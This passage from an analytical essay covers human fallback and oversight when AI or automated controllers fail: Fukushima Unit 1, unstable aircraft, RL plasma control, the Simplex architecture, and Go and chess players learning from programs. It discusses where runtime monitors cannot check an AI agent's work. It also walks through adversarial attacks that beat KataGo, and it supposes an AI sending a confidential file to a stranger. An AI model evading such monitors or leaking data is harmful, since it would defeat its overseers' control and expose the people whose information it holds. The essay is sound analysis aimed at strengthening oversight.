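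The decision to close the valve at 18:25 is the clearest example. The crew correctly judged that the condenser was not working properly, but wrongly suspected that it was short of water. Seven months later the tank was still 65 percent full, although no one had refilled it. INPO found that the supervisor knew how long the water should last and had told the crew, yet he agreed to close the valve because he could not rule out that some unknown fault had drained the tank. The committee estimated that the closure made almost no difference to the reactor, because the condenser was barely working.

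Managers in the emergency centre, which was in a separate building, heard that the condenser valve had been opened at 18:18 and concluded that the condenser was running. The supervisor remembered telling the centre by telephone that there was little steam and that the condenser was not functioning, but he did not recall saying that the crew had closed the valve. The man who took the call understood that the condenser was running and that its tank might need more water. Notes made at the centre record the openings at 18:18 and 21:30, but not the closure between them. The managers were more worried about Unit 2, where the cooling was working. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, did not realise that Unit 1's condenser was out of action until about 23:50, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017).

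Poor communication only partly explains the managers' mistake, because they had other warnings. They knew the water level had been falling, and at about 17:15 their own engineers estimated that it would reach the top of the fuel within an hour. They also heard about the radiation at the doors. After the 18:18 report, they should have asked why the crew had needed to open a valve that normally stayed open. When the committee later asked TEPCO staff what containment isolation valves do if the power fails, they all said they thought the valves would close. Nobody in the centre applied that knowledge to the condenser that night.

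Yoshida told the committee that he had been too occupied with incoming information to assess it as a whole. He and his staff were dealing with six reactors, and the tsunami had disabled the computer display they had trained with, which showed the state of each one. INPO noted that the station's drills did not periodically include mistaken reports or the loss of such sources of information.

The loss of instruments created the uncertainty, and the telephone misunderstanding prolonged it for the managers. Inexperience alone explains the crew's trouble less well, since a practised crew would also have faced a dark panel. But practice without instruments might have taught the crew and the managers to look for indirect signs and to repeat a critical message until the listener understood it. A single accident cannot show how much time that would have saved.

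### Would earlier cooling have prevented the meltdown?

In December 2011 the Mainichi newspaper reported that, according to an analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a public body, Unit 1 would not have melted down if the condenser had started within an hour of the tsunami. The JNES study, *Analysis of isolation condenser behavior at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, had first checked its computer model against the plant's records. The model assumed that the condenser removed heat as designed, and it reproduced the reactor's pressure and water level well for about the first hour after the earthquake.

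TEPCO replied the same day in *Comments concerning the page 2 article in the December 9 morning edition* (2011). It had calculated that the water dropped to the top of the fuel by 17:46, so the core was already exposed when the crew reopened the valves at 18:18. TEPCO concluded that the core would have been damaged whether or not the condenser ran after that. The company also denied any operational oversight, saying the crew had followed the manual.

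The two claims are compatible because JNES considered a start before about 16:40, while TEPCO's argument concerned what the crew did at 18:18. A separate simulation by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2012) supports both. The agency modelled the actual sequence and found that the fuel was already hotter than 1,000°C by the time the crew opened the valves. When the simulated condenser started no later than 8,400 seconds after the earthquake, or about 17:06, and kept running, the fuel stayed covered and cool. Tamai, Akimoto and Takase (2012), in *Study on Influence of Isolation Condenser*, explain that cooling depends on natural circulation of steam and water, and comes too late once a core short of water has heated up.

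The state of the core at 18:18 is less certain than TEPCO's first reply implied. TEPCO's *１号機非常用復水器における除熱状況について*, a later study of the condenser's performance, cites calculations in which the water was only slightly below the top of the fuel at that time. Yamamoto, Narabayashi and colleagues, in *非常用復水器を用いた静的冷却系に関する研究*, calculated that a properly working condenser could still have removed the decay heat then. This does not establish that it could have saved the core, because the condenser could not replace the lost water.

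None of these calculations shows that the crew could have started the condenser in time. They had no power for the outer valves until the lamps came back on. The inner valves needed alternating current or someone inside the containment to turn them by hand. Takinami therefore blames the design, since the inner valves made recovery impossible however skilled the operators were. INPO also considered it unclear whether anyone could have started the condenser after the blackout.

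The Science Council's working group notes that the cooling systems in Units 2 to 6 had valves that stayed in position when power failed. It argues that with such valves, Unit 1's condenser might have run for about eight more hours and delayed the meltdown. The group overlooks valve 3A, which was probably closed when the power failed and would have stayed closed. The crew would still have had to open it, but they would have faced one closed valve outside the containment instead of four that were fully or partly closed.

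An earlier diagnosis would mainly have given people more time to get water into the reactor by other means. The fire pump was ready by 17:30, but it could not push water in against the reactor's high pressure. Operators first had to release steam through a relief valve, which required batteries totalling 120 volts. The crew understood this, but the committee found no sign that the emergency centre tried to collect those batteries that evening. On TEPCO's timing, the core was exposed less than an hour after the gauge reading disappeared at 16:56. Earlier action could have brought water sooner, but it might well have come too late to prevent all damage. The working group was not certain that the meltdown was preventable.

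### The written procedure and the practised one

Between 15:03 and 15:37, a crew that had never operated the condenser stopped both of its circuits and then controlled the reactor's pressure with one of them. A clear procedure and a working panel were enough for this, so people can sometimes take over a task without hands-on practice.

The same crew struggled to work out the state of the plant without the panel. The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were likewise better at handling the aircraft than at diagnosing problems. At Unit 1, the written procedure covered the easier part of the job. The plant had no procedure for checking whether the condenser was working after a blackout, and no drill in which anyone could have discovered the need for one.

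An instructor who knew the circuit could have built such a drill, because the closing signal was part of the reactor's design. The Unit 1 crew discovered the gap in their preparation during the accident, whereas Mission Control had found its own gap, over computer alarms, in a simulation before Apollo 11.

A plant run by an AI could have the same weakness if its owner keeps a manual shutdown procedure that nobody practices. The AI might fail partway through a sequence of actions, as the power at Unit 1 failed between two movements of a valve, and its displays might fail at the same time. Operators who know which switch to use would still have to find out what state the plant was in. Drills with the AI switched off will test whether they can do this only if some drills also remove the information the AI normally supplies.

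After Fukushima, INPO recommended more realistic training, including for accidents that affect several reactors at once. The abstract of *The Human Aspect of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2016), a conference talk by Akira Kawano and Takafumi Anegawa of TEPCO, describes the company's own changes. TEPCO introduced a new command system and trained staff to use it, revised the programme for shift workers and first responders, and began holding more extensive and more frequent emergency drills. The abstract gives no results from those drills, so it is not evidence that crews now diagnose a darkened plant any faster.

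## Aircraft and fusion plasmas that people are too slow to control

At Fukushima, the operators had hours to find out whether the cooling was working, and practice might have helped them use that time better. Some systems go out of control before a person can begin to react. They include aircraft that only a computer can keep steady and the plasmas that fusion researchers hold in place with magnets. For these systems, engineers have had to find fallbacks that do not rely on anyone taking over by hand.

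### Why engineers build unstable aircraft

If a gust lifts the nose of a stable aircraft, the airflow pushes it back down. On an unstable aircraft, the airflow pushes the nose further up, and the disturbance grows until something opposes it.

Engineers accept instability because stability reduces performance. A conventional aircraft balances the lift of its wing with a downward push from the tail, which adds drag. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984, avoided this drag (NASA, 2021) but was highly unstable. Designers made fighters such as the F-16 less stable for the same reason, and because an aircraft that does not resist changes in pitch can manoeuvre faster.

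The X-29's flight computers supplied the missing stability. From the aircraft's speed and attitude (its angle to the horizon), they calculated how it was starting to diverge and moved the control surfaces to stop it, with up to 40 commands a second. The pilot still chose where to go, and the computers converted his stick movements into movements of the control surfaces while keeping the aircraft stable. To take over, he would have had to make the stabilising corrections himself.

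### The reaction-time limit

Whether a pilot could do that depends on how quickly a disturbance grows. In the simplest model, it grows at a rate proportional to its size *x*:

*x*′(*t*) = *r* *x*(*t*).

The disturbance then doubles every ln 2 / *r* seconds. Now suppose the pilot pushes back in proportion to the error as it was *d* seconds earlier, where *d* is the time he takes to notice it and move the stick:

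*x*′(*t*) = *r* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*).

The strength of his correction, *k*, must be greater than *r*, or the error grows faster than he corrects it. But he is responding to an old error, so if *k* is too large, the correction keeps pushing after the nose is level, and each swing is larger than the last.

The upper limit is the *k* at which the swings neither grow nor shrink. For swings with angular frequency ω, the equation holds only if tan(ω*d*) = ω/*r* and *k* = *r*/cos(ω*d*). Between zero and 90 degrees, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle in radians, so the first condition has a solution in that range only if *r* × *d* is less than 1. As this product approaches 1, the largest usable *k* falls to *r*, and once the product reaches 1, no strength of correction works.

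A practised person takes about 0.2 seconds to respond to a simple signal. With that delay, the growth rate must be below 5 per second, so the shortest manageable doubling time is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.14 seconds.

Anticipation raises the limit. A pilot who also reacts to how fast the nose is moving can, in the ideal case, manage any product below 2, which halves the shortest manageable doubling time to 0.07 seconds. A controller with a good model can go further by predicting where the system will be when its correction takes effect, allowing for the corrections already on their way. Perfect prediction would remove the limit, but in practice any error in the prediction grows during the delay by a factor of *e* to the power *rd*, which is 2.7 when the product is 1 and about 20 when it is 3. Even so, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the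 EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, cite work on another Chinese fusion machine, EAST, in which compensating for delay widened the range of growth rates that engineers could control.

People have flown unstable aircraft, including the Wright brothers' machines, which were unstable in pitch. The brothers kept the layout that caused this until 1910. According to Papachristodoulou and Culick, in *Flight Mechanics of the Wright Aircraft 1903-1912*, the instability was an unwitting by-product of the design. Commonly quoted times for a pitch disturbance to double are about half a second for the 1903 Flyer and 0.12 to 0.15 seconds for the X-29 at its most unstable. These figures are rough because the doubling time changes with speed and loading.

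With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the Flyer's pilot could use any correction strength from just above *r* to about five times *r*, so he could misjudge it badly and still stay in the air. With the same delay, a doubling time of 0.15 seconds limits the usable strengths to between *r* and about 1.13 times *r*, and at 0.12 seconds no strength works. A one-second lapse would let a disturbance grow fourfold on the Flyer and at least a hundredfold on the X-29.

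The Wrights practised on gliders first and still found the Flyer hard to control. Their longest flight on the first day lasted 59 seconds. People could learn to fly it, but for practical purposes no one could stabilise the X-29 by hand. The formula overstates what a pilot can do, because real control surfaces take time to move and an aircraft's pitching motion is harder to control than a single growing number. An exceptional pilot who anticipated the motion might hold the X-29 steady for a moment, but could not rely on doing so for a whole flight.

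### Teaching a network to hold a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to keep hot plasma, an electrically charged gas, away from its walls. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes its position unstable. Without control, any movement up or down grows exponentially. Automatic controllers usually correct this by adjusting the currents in the magnet coils, so there is no tradition of manual control to go back to.

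In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced those controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network took in about 90 measurements of magnetic fields and currents and set the voltages for 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. Other processing took up half of each 100-microsecond cycle, leaving the network 50 microseconds to compute.

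The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. Training used simulated plasmas and typically took one to three days with 5,000 simulators running in parallel. The simulations included the real machine's delays and sensor noise, and varied plasma properties that the researchers could not measure directly. A run ended with a penalty if the plasma entered conditions that the simulator was known to model badly, so the network learned to avoid them. The team then used the trained network on TCV without further adjustment.

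In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. The network completed a basic sequence of manoeuvres with a typical shape error of 0.75 centimetres. In a harder test, it held a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, with a growth rate above 1.4 kilohertz. If that means 1,400 per second, an uncorrected error would double in half a millisecond, and a displacement of one millimetre would grow to 25 centimetres in about four milliseconds.

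Larger machines can have slower instabilities. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) examined plasmas like those planned for ARC, a proposed power plant. In the fastest case, the instability grew at a rate of 11.2 per second, and control failed within 0.8 seconds because the coils, limited to 500 volts, could not push back hard enough. Control therefore depends on the strength of the coils as well as the speed of the computer.

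| System | Growth rate *r* (per second) | Doubling time | Delay at which *r* × *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | about 1.4 | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| X-29 at its most unstable | about 4.6 to 5.8 | 0.12 to 0.15 s | 0.17 to 0.22 s |
| Fastest ARC-like plasma | 11.2 | 0.06 s | 0.09 s |
| TCV, moderately stretched plasma | 150 | 4.6 ms | 6.7 ms |
| TCV, strongly stretched plasma | 1,400 | 0.5 ms | 0.7 ms |

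The TCV network also held two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably have done this too, but only with a great deal of engineering. The network saved design work on tasks that conventional controllers could often do, so a conventional controller can be a realistic fallback.

Another result suggests a way to reduce the need for a fallback. When the researchers specified only the plasma's position and current, not its shape, the network produced a less stretched plasma without the vertical instability. An operator willing to give up some performance could ask for such a plasma deliberately.

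### From Lausanne to larger experiments

Later projects have mostly kept the conventional controllers available. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used a network to control the plasma's shape on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The network ran 4,000 times a second. They tested it at the end of discharges to avoid disturbing other experiments. The ordinary vertical controller, which runs 20,000 times a second, could stay on alongside the network. In one discharge they switched that controller off after three seconds, and control was no worse. But the heating was stronger than in the network's reference case, and the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall.

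On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues let a network control vertical position for short periods in more than ten discharges. In seven that they analysed, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the usual controller's, and it used less voltage. The usual controller took over again when each period ended. In one discharge, the plasma current began to fall while the network was still controlling position, and its control visibly deteriorated.

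*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a system that runs several learned models and sends requests for heating, gas and other adjustments to lower-level controllers. Rothstein told SciTechDaily, in *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, that a focused operator responds "on the order of seconds", while PACMAN takes about 20 milliseconds. In one experiment, a model predicted an instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, early enough for the system to avoid it. An earlier Princeton model gave up to 300 milliseconds' warning, which Princeton Engineering (2024) compared to a slow blink. Because operators take seconds to respond, such forecasts help a machine far more than a person.

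### What happens when control fails

A plasma that drifts too far hits the wall. This can end in a disruption, in which the plasma loses its heat and then its current. The collapsing current induces currents in the surrounding metal, which interact with the magnetic field to produce large forces. In a recent series of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 95 ended in disruptions, and Xing and colleagues attribute 77 percent of those to loss of vertical control. That is a high rate of disruption compared with JET, a large tokamak in Britain, where better operating methods cut the rate from about 15 percent to below 4 percent over a decade.

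Even the shutdown has to follow a tight schedule. *Runaway electron generation in disruptions mitigated by deuterium and noble gas injection* (2025) reports that in SPARC, an American tokamak project, the current can tolerably take between 3.2 and 40 milliseconds to collapse. Heinrich, Papp and Jachmich (2026) write in *Evolution of SPI-induced disruptions in ASDEX Upgrade* that ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will use shattered pellet injection to soften disruptions. The system fires fragments of frozen material into the plasma so that the plasma radiates its energy away instead of dumping it on a few parts of the wall. Afterwards no plasma is left to control, and the machine is safe if the protection has worked.

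An aircraft has no equivalent state in the air, so its designers put more effort into keeping the controller running. The X-29 carried three digital flight computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two took over. This works well when parts fail one at a time, but three computers running the same faulty program may all produce the same error. A backup of a different design therefore adds protection that a fourth copy would not.

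If everything else fails, the crew of a military aircraft can save themselves by ejecting and abandoning the aircraft, as Armstrong did from his lunar landing trainer. Airline passengers cannot eject.

People still have work to do around these systems. Operators set PACMAN's goals, for example, while its software enforces hardware limits regardless of a model's output. Physicists study each discharge afterwards and adjust the controllers before the next. They need to understand the plasma and the controllers well, but they have minutes or days to apply that knowledge.

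### The Simplex architecture

An engineer who keeps a simpler controller in reserve has to decide when it should take over. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha set out an influential answer, the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems ran. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

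Before the system runs, engineers work out its recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of safe conditions that the backup can always keep the system within once it takes control. The region excludes some conditions that are safe only for the moment, such as when a diving aircraft has not yet hit the ground but is already too low to pull up.

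The advanced controller then runs the system. At every time step, the monitor checks whether the system is still inside the recoverable region by at least a safety margin. This margin is often the system's fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the length of the time step. If the system gets closer to the region's edge than the margin allows, the backup takes over. The monitor can return control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

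In the simple model of a growing disturbance, suppose the coils can push a plasma back at a speed of at most *U*. The instability pushes it outwards at speed *rx*, so the backup can recover it only while *x* is less than *U*/*r*. Near that edge, the advanced controller could at worst push outwards at full strength, which would move the plasma at nearly 2*U*. With a time step of Δ*t*, the margin is therefore 2*U*Δ*t*, or a fraction 2*r*Δ*t* of the distance to the edge. For TCV's fastest plasma and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the fraction is 28 percent, so the backup has to take over when the plasma is 72 percent of the way to the edge. If the step were 0.36 milliseconds, the margin would cover the whole recoverable region and the advanced controller could never run. A person is too slow to serve as either the monitor or the backup.

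The architecture suits physical systems whose dangers engineers can define. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. The system's backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

### What the safety argument assumes

Engineers need a reliable model to draw the recoverable region. They have good equations for aircraft and plasmas, though the TCV simulator represented some regimes badly. Testing can fill some gaps. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, ran a learned controller through 1,024 simulated plasma start-ups on EAST, with a conventional controller handling vertical stability. The learned controller formed the intended type of plasma in 86 percent of cases and still held it at the end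 in 58 percent. These figures were 59 and 28 percent where the target current was highest. Such tests show where the controller tends to fail, but they can miss dangerous conditions between the sampled ones, and they share any errors in the simulator used to train it.

The monitor has to measure the right things and keep working when other equipment fails. At Fukushima's Unit 1, the pipe-break detector signalled the cooling valves to close when it lost power. PACMAN checks its measurements for errors and does not run a model if an essential sensor is unavailable. That prevents commands based on bad data, but another controller still has to manage the plasma.

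A sound monitor can also be too cautious. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes the difficulty of balancing safety against performance in the switching rule and of avoiding abrupt changes when control passes between the two controllers. On EXL-50U, the handovers followed a timetable, so the network kept control while its performance declined. A monitor tracking the plasma's position could have triggered the handover earlier.

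Engineers disagree about how thoroughly the backup must be proven safe. Some verify the backup, monitor and switching rule thoroughly so that nobody has to verify the advanced controller. Others assume nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the backup is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among F-16s even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. This allows a wider choice of backups, but the checks still require a clear definition of a collision and a way to predict one.

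### Where Simplex breaks down for open-ended AI work

When an AI runs a software project or negotiates a contract, the first assumption to fail is that the safe region is known. A few measurements are enough to predict whether an aircraft can still pull up, but the state of a negotiation includes what the other side believes and wants, and nobody can calculate when it becomes too late for any reply to rescue the deal. Some harms also happen in a single step. Once an AI has sent a confidential file to a stranger, a backup controller cannot recall it, and there may have been no gradual change beforehand for a monitor to notice.

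A monitor can still check some of what an AI does. Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit, block access to unapproved servers or require a copy before anything is deleted. It can't reliably tell whether a contract clause will prove harmful or a program contains a subtle flaw. A monitor able to judge such things would need much of the AI's own ability, and its owners would then have to establish that the monitor was trustworthy. The plasma calculation also allowed for the worst command the controller could send. Engineers can't do the same for an AI that writes messages and programs, because they can't list everything it might write.

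No simple, verified program can take over the negotiation either, so the backup usually has to stop the work. Stopping is good enough if a half-finished contract can wait for a person to pick it up. If others depend on the work continuing, the backup has to provide a reduced service, which someone has to design and test while the AI is still running normally. Simplex is more promising for an AI that controls a physical process, because engineers can measure pressure and temperature and know how to shut the process down. This includes slower industrial processes in which operators have minutes to respond.

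## What Go and chess players learned from stronger machines

No training will let a person react within half a millisecond, so fusion engineers have little reason to teach anyone to steer a plasma by hand. In Go and chess, a player can often think about a move for several minutes, and the best programs still win because their moves are better. Professionals have studied these programs closely for about ten years, which is the nearest thing to simulator training for superhuman work. Their experience offers some evidence on whether people can learn a skill that only a machine has had.

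### How the programs trained

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of opposing stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Its engineers first trained it to predict the moves in human games, then improved it by having it play against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in Go and chess by playing only against itself.

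*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the same procedure in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. For each position, a neural network estimates the chance of winning and gives a probability for each possible next move. A search program uses these numbers to explore continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to reproduce the search's choices and to predict who won the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of games.

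This process stores AlphaZero's chess knowledge in the numerical settings of its network, with no written explanation, so people who want to learn from AlphaZero have to study its moves or examine the network.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In 2023, Shin and colleagues published a study in the journal PNAS of how professional Go changed between 1950 and 2021, based on more than 5.8 million moves. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's choice. Game results could not have shown whether professionals as a group had improved, because they mostly play each other and half of them lose however good they all become.

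The quality of the moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and tended to be better than earlier novelties. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites the study as evidence that players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies.

Some of the improvement may come from memory, because a professional can memorize the openings a program plays most often and score well on this measure without knowing why the moves work. New moves don't prove understanding either, since a player can find one on a computer at home and repeat it in a tournament. The moves were also scored by the same kind of program that the players had trained with, so the measure would count a mistake shared by the players and the program as good play.

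In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked well beyond the opening. They measured strategic tension, their term for how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They placed an extra stone at random, used KataGo to see which groups and contested areas gained or lost from it together, and repeated this many times. When tension is high, a single move can affect several fights at once.

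Between 1980 and 2026, tension over the first 200 moves of professional games rose close to the level of a superhuman program. Memorised openings are unlikely to explain the whole rise, although an opening copied from a program could make the later game more complicated. Random moves produce even more tension for most of the game, so high tension alone is not a sign of skill.

AlphaGo may have accelerated the rise in tension, but it can't have started it. Tension began to rise after 2008, when much weaker programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing, and peaked between 2016 and 2019.

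Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals' error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter complicated positions, but they still handle them less accurately than programs do. Similarly, a plant that is safe under an AI's precise control might not be safe under an operator who copies the AI's methods.

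### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

Go professionals chose for themselves what to study. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract specific new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to leading chess players. Nobody had named these ideas, so instead of searching by description, the researchers looked for patterns in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a position.

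From any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Let *z*⁺(*t*) be the activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) the activations at the same point in a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* for which

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) > *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*.

The weighted sum is then higher throughout the better line, as it would be if *v* represented something the plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They chose the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which sets most weights to zero and removes irrelevant information, and called it a concept. They used other positions where the same weights separated the good line from the bad one as examples of the concept.

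The researchers looked for advanced concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's examples. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less, so the earlier version was learning something specific to the concept. This filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

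The second filter tested for novelty by keeping a concept only if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates. Because the test compares samples of games, a concept that passes may still be one a player has had but nobody recorded.

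Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then took a three-stage test. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, without being told what they were, and had four puzzles per concept at each stage. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

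| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined success rate almost doubled. But the study describes no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle difficulty varied, and that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. A good comparison would have been to have grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions for the same length of time, as the researchers did with the software they taught.

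The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call significant. But the changes vary so much that the standard error across the 13 concepts should be at least 0.3. In a sign test, which counts only how many scores rose and fell, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues themselves call the study a proof of concept.

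One puzzle gives a good idea of what the players were trying to learn. AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

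Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They couldn't fully state what the puzzles taught, although they could select good examples and mark the answers.

The grandmasters could learn from examples alone partly because they and AlphaZero already shared many concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, even though it had not been trained on human games. But the overlap may be smallest in the parts that make a program strong. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers.

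### How far behind the players remain

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is rated *D* points below an opponent, the expected share of the points is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

For a gap of 800 points, this gives 1/101, or about 1 percent. A draw is worth half a point, so the weaker player could expect something like two draws and 98 losses in 100 games.

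That is a realistic gap. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the grandmaster study, lists one participant with a rating between 2600 and 2700 and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Rating lists for chess programs put the strongest above 3500. The comparison is rough because the programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

If lessons from a machine raised a grandmaster's rating by 100 points, a huge gain at that level, he could expect to score 64 percent against his former self. Against a program that had been 800 points ahead of him, his expected score would rise from 1 percent to 1.7 percent. People can therefore learn a lot from a machine and still be far from able to replace it.

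This matters more when the work involves an opponent. If a trading firm or a network's defenders lose their AI while their rivals still have one, human skill may help as little as it does in the chess match. A power plant has no opponent, so an expected score of 1 percent doesn't measure how well a crew could run it at reduced output.

### Beating a program without matching it

People have also beaten superhuman Go programs, using a strategy that a computer found. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to win against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its training used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

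The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early, but this worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

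The winning strategy is to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players later used the strategy against several other leading programs.

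Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the weakness. In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary from winning, but a retrained one won 56 percent of its games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily. Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders also failed, as did replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another. It was easy to defend against any particular attack, but the researchers could always train a new one that worked.

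Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo failed against them even after training on the earlier versions, but people found all the versions about equally easy to defend against. Amateurs easily learn to recognise the danger, so someone much weaker than KataGo could watch its games for rings and step in to save them. That person would have to rely on their own judgement, because KataGo's confidence does not drop until it is too late.

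This is a narrow form of checking skill. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited either weakness before. People needed a long automated search to find the fault, but could then understand it with ordinary Go knowledge. Someone watching only for rings would also miss other faults. Tseng and colleagues found one in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions another superhuman program that often mishandled ladders, a pattern beginners learn.

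A plant's owner could use the same approach on a learned controller. Engineers would train an adversary to create difficult conditions for a copy of the controller in simulation, then show operators the failures it found. This seems more achievable than teaching operators to match the controller, but it still requires an accurate simulator and a clear definition of failure, such as the final score provides in Go.

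### What carries over from games

Chess and Go offer learners nearly ideal conditions. The rules never change, a program can evaluate a move immediately, practice costs almost nothing, and a lost game harms nobody. Players can also practise on the game itself, whereas Apollo's engineers had to build a simulator and work out where it was wrong. Someone learning to run a chemical plant or treat patients the way an AI does might wait days or months to see the result of a decision, and might never find out what a different decision would have done.

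Schut and colleagues chose the grandmasters because they expected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could absorb these ideas, and they suggested that others might need a different teaching method. The players had time to think about each puzzle, and the researchers report no later test of what the players remembered. An operator taking over from a failed AI would need to recall the lesson months after learning it, and might have only minutes to do so.

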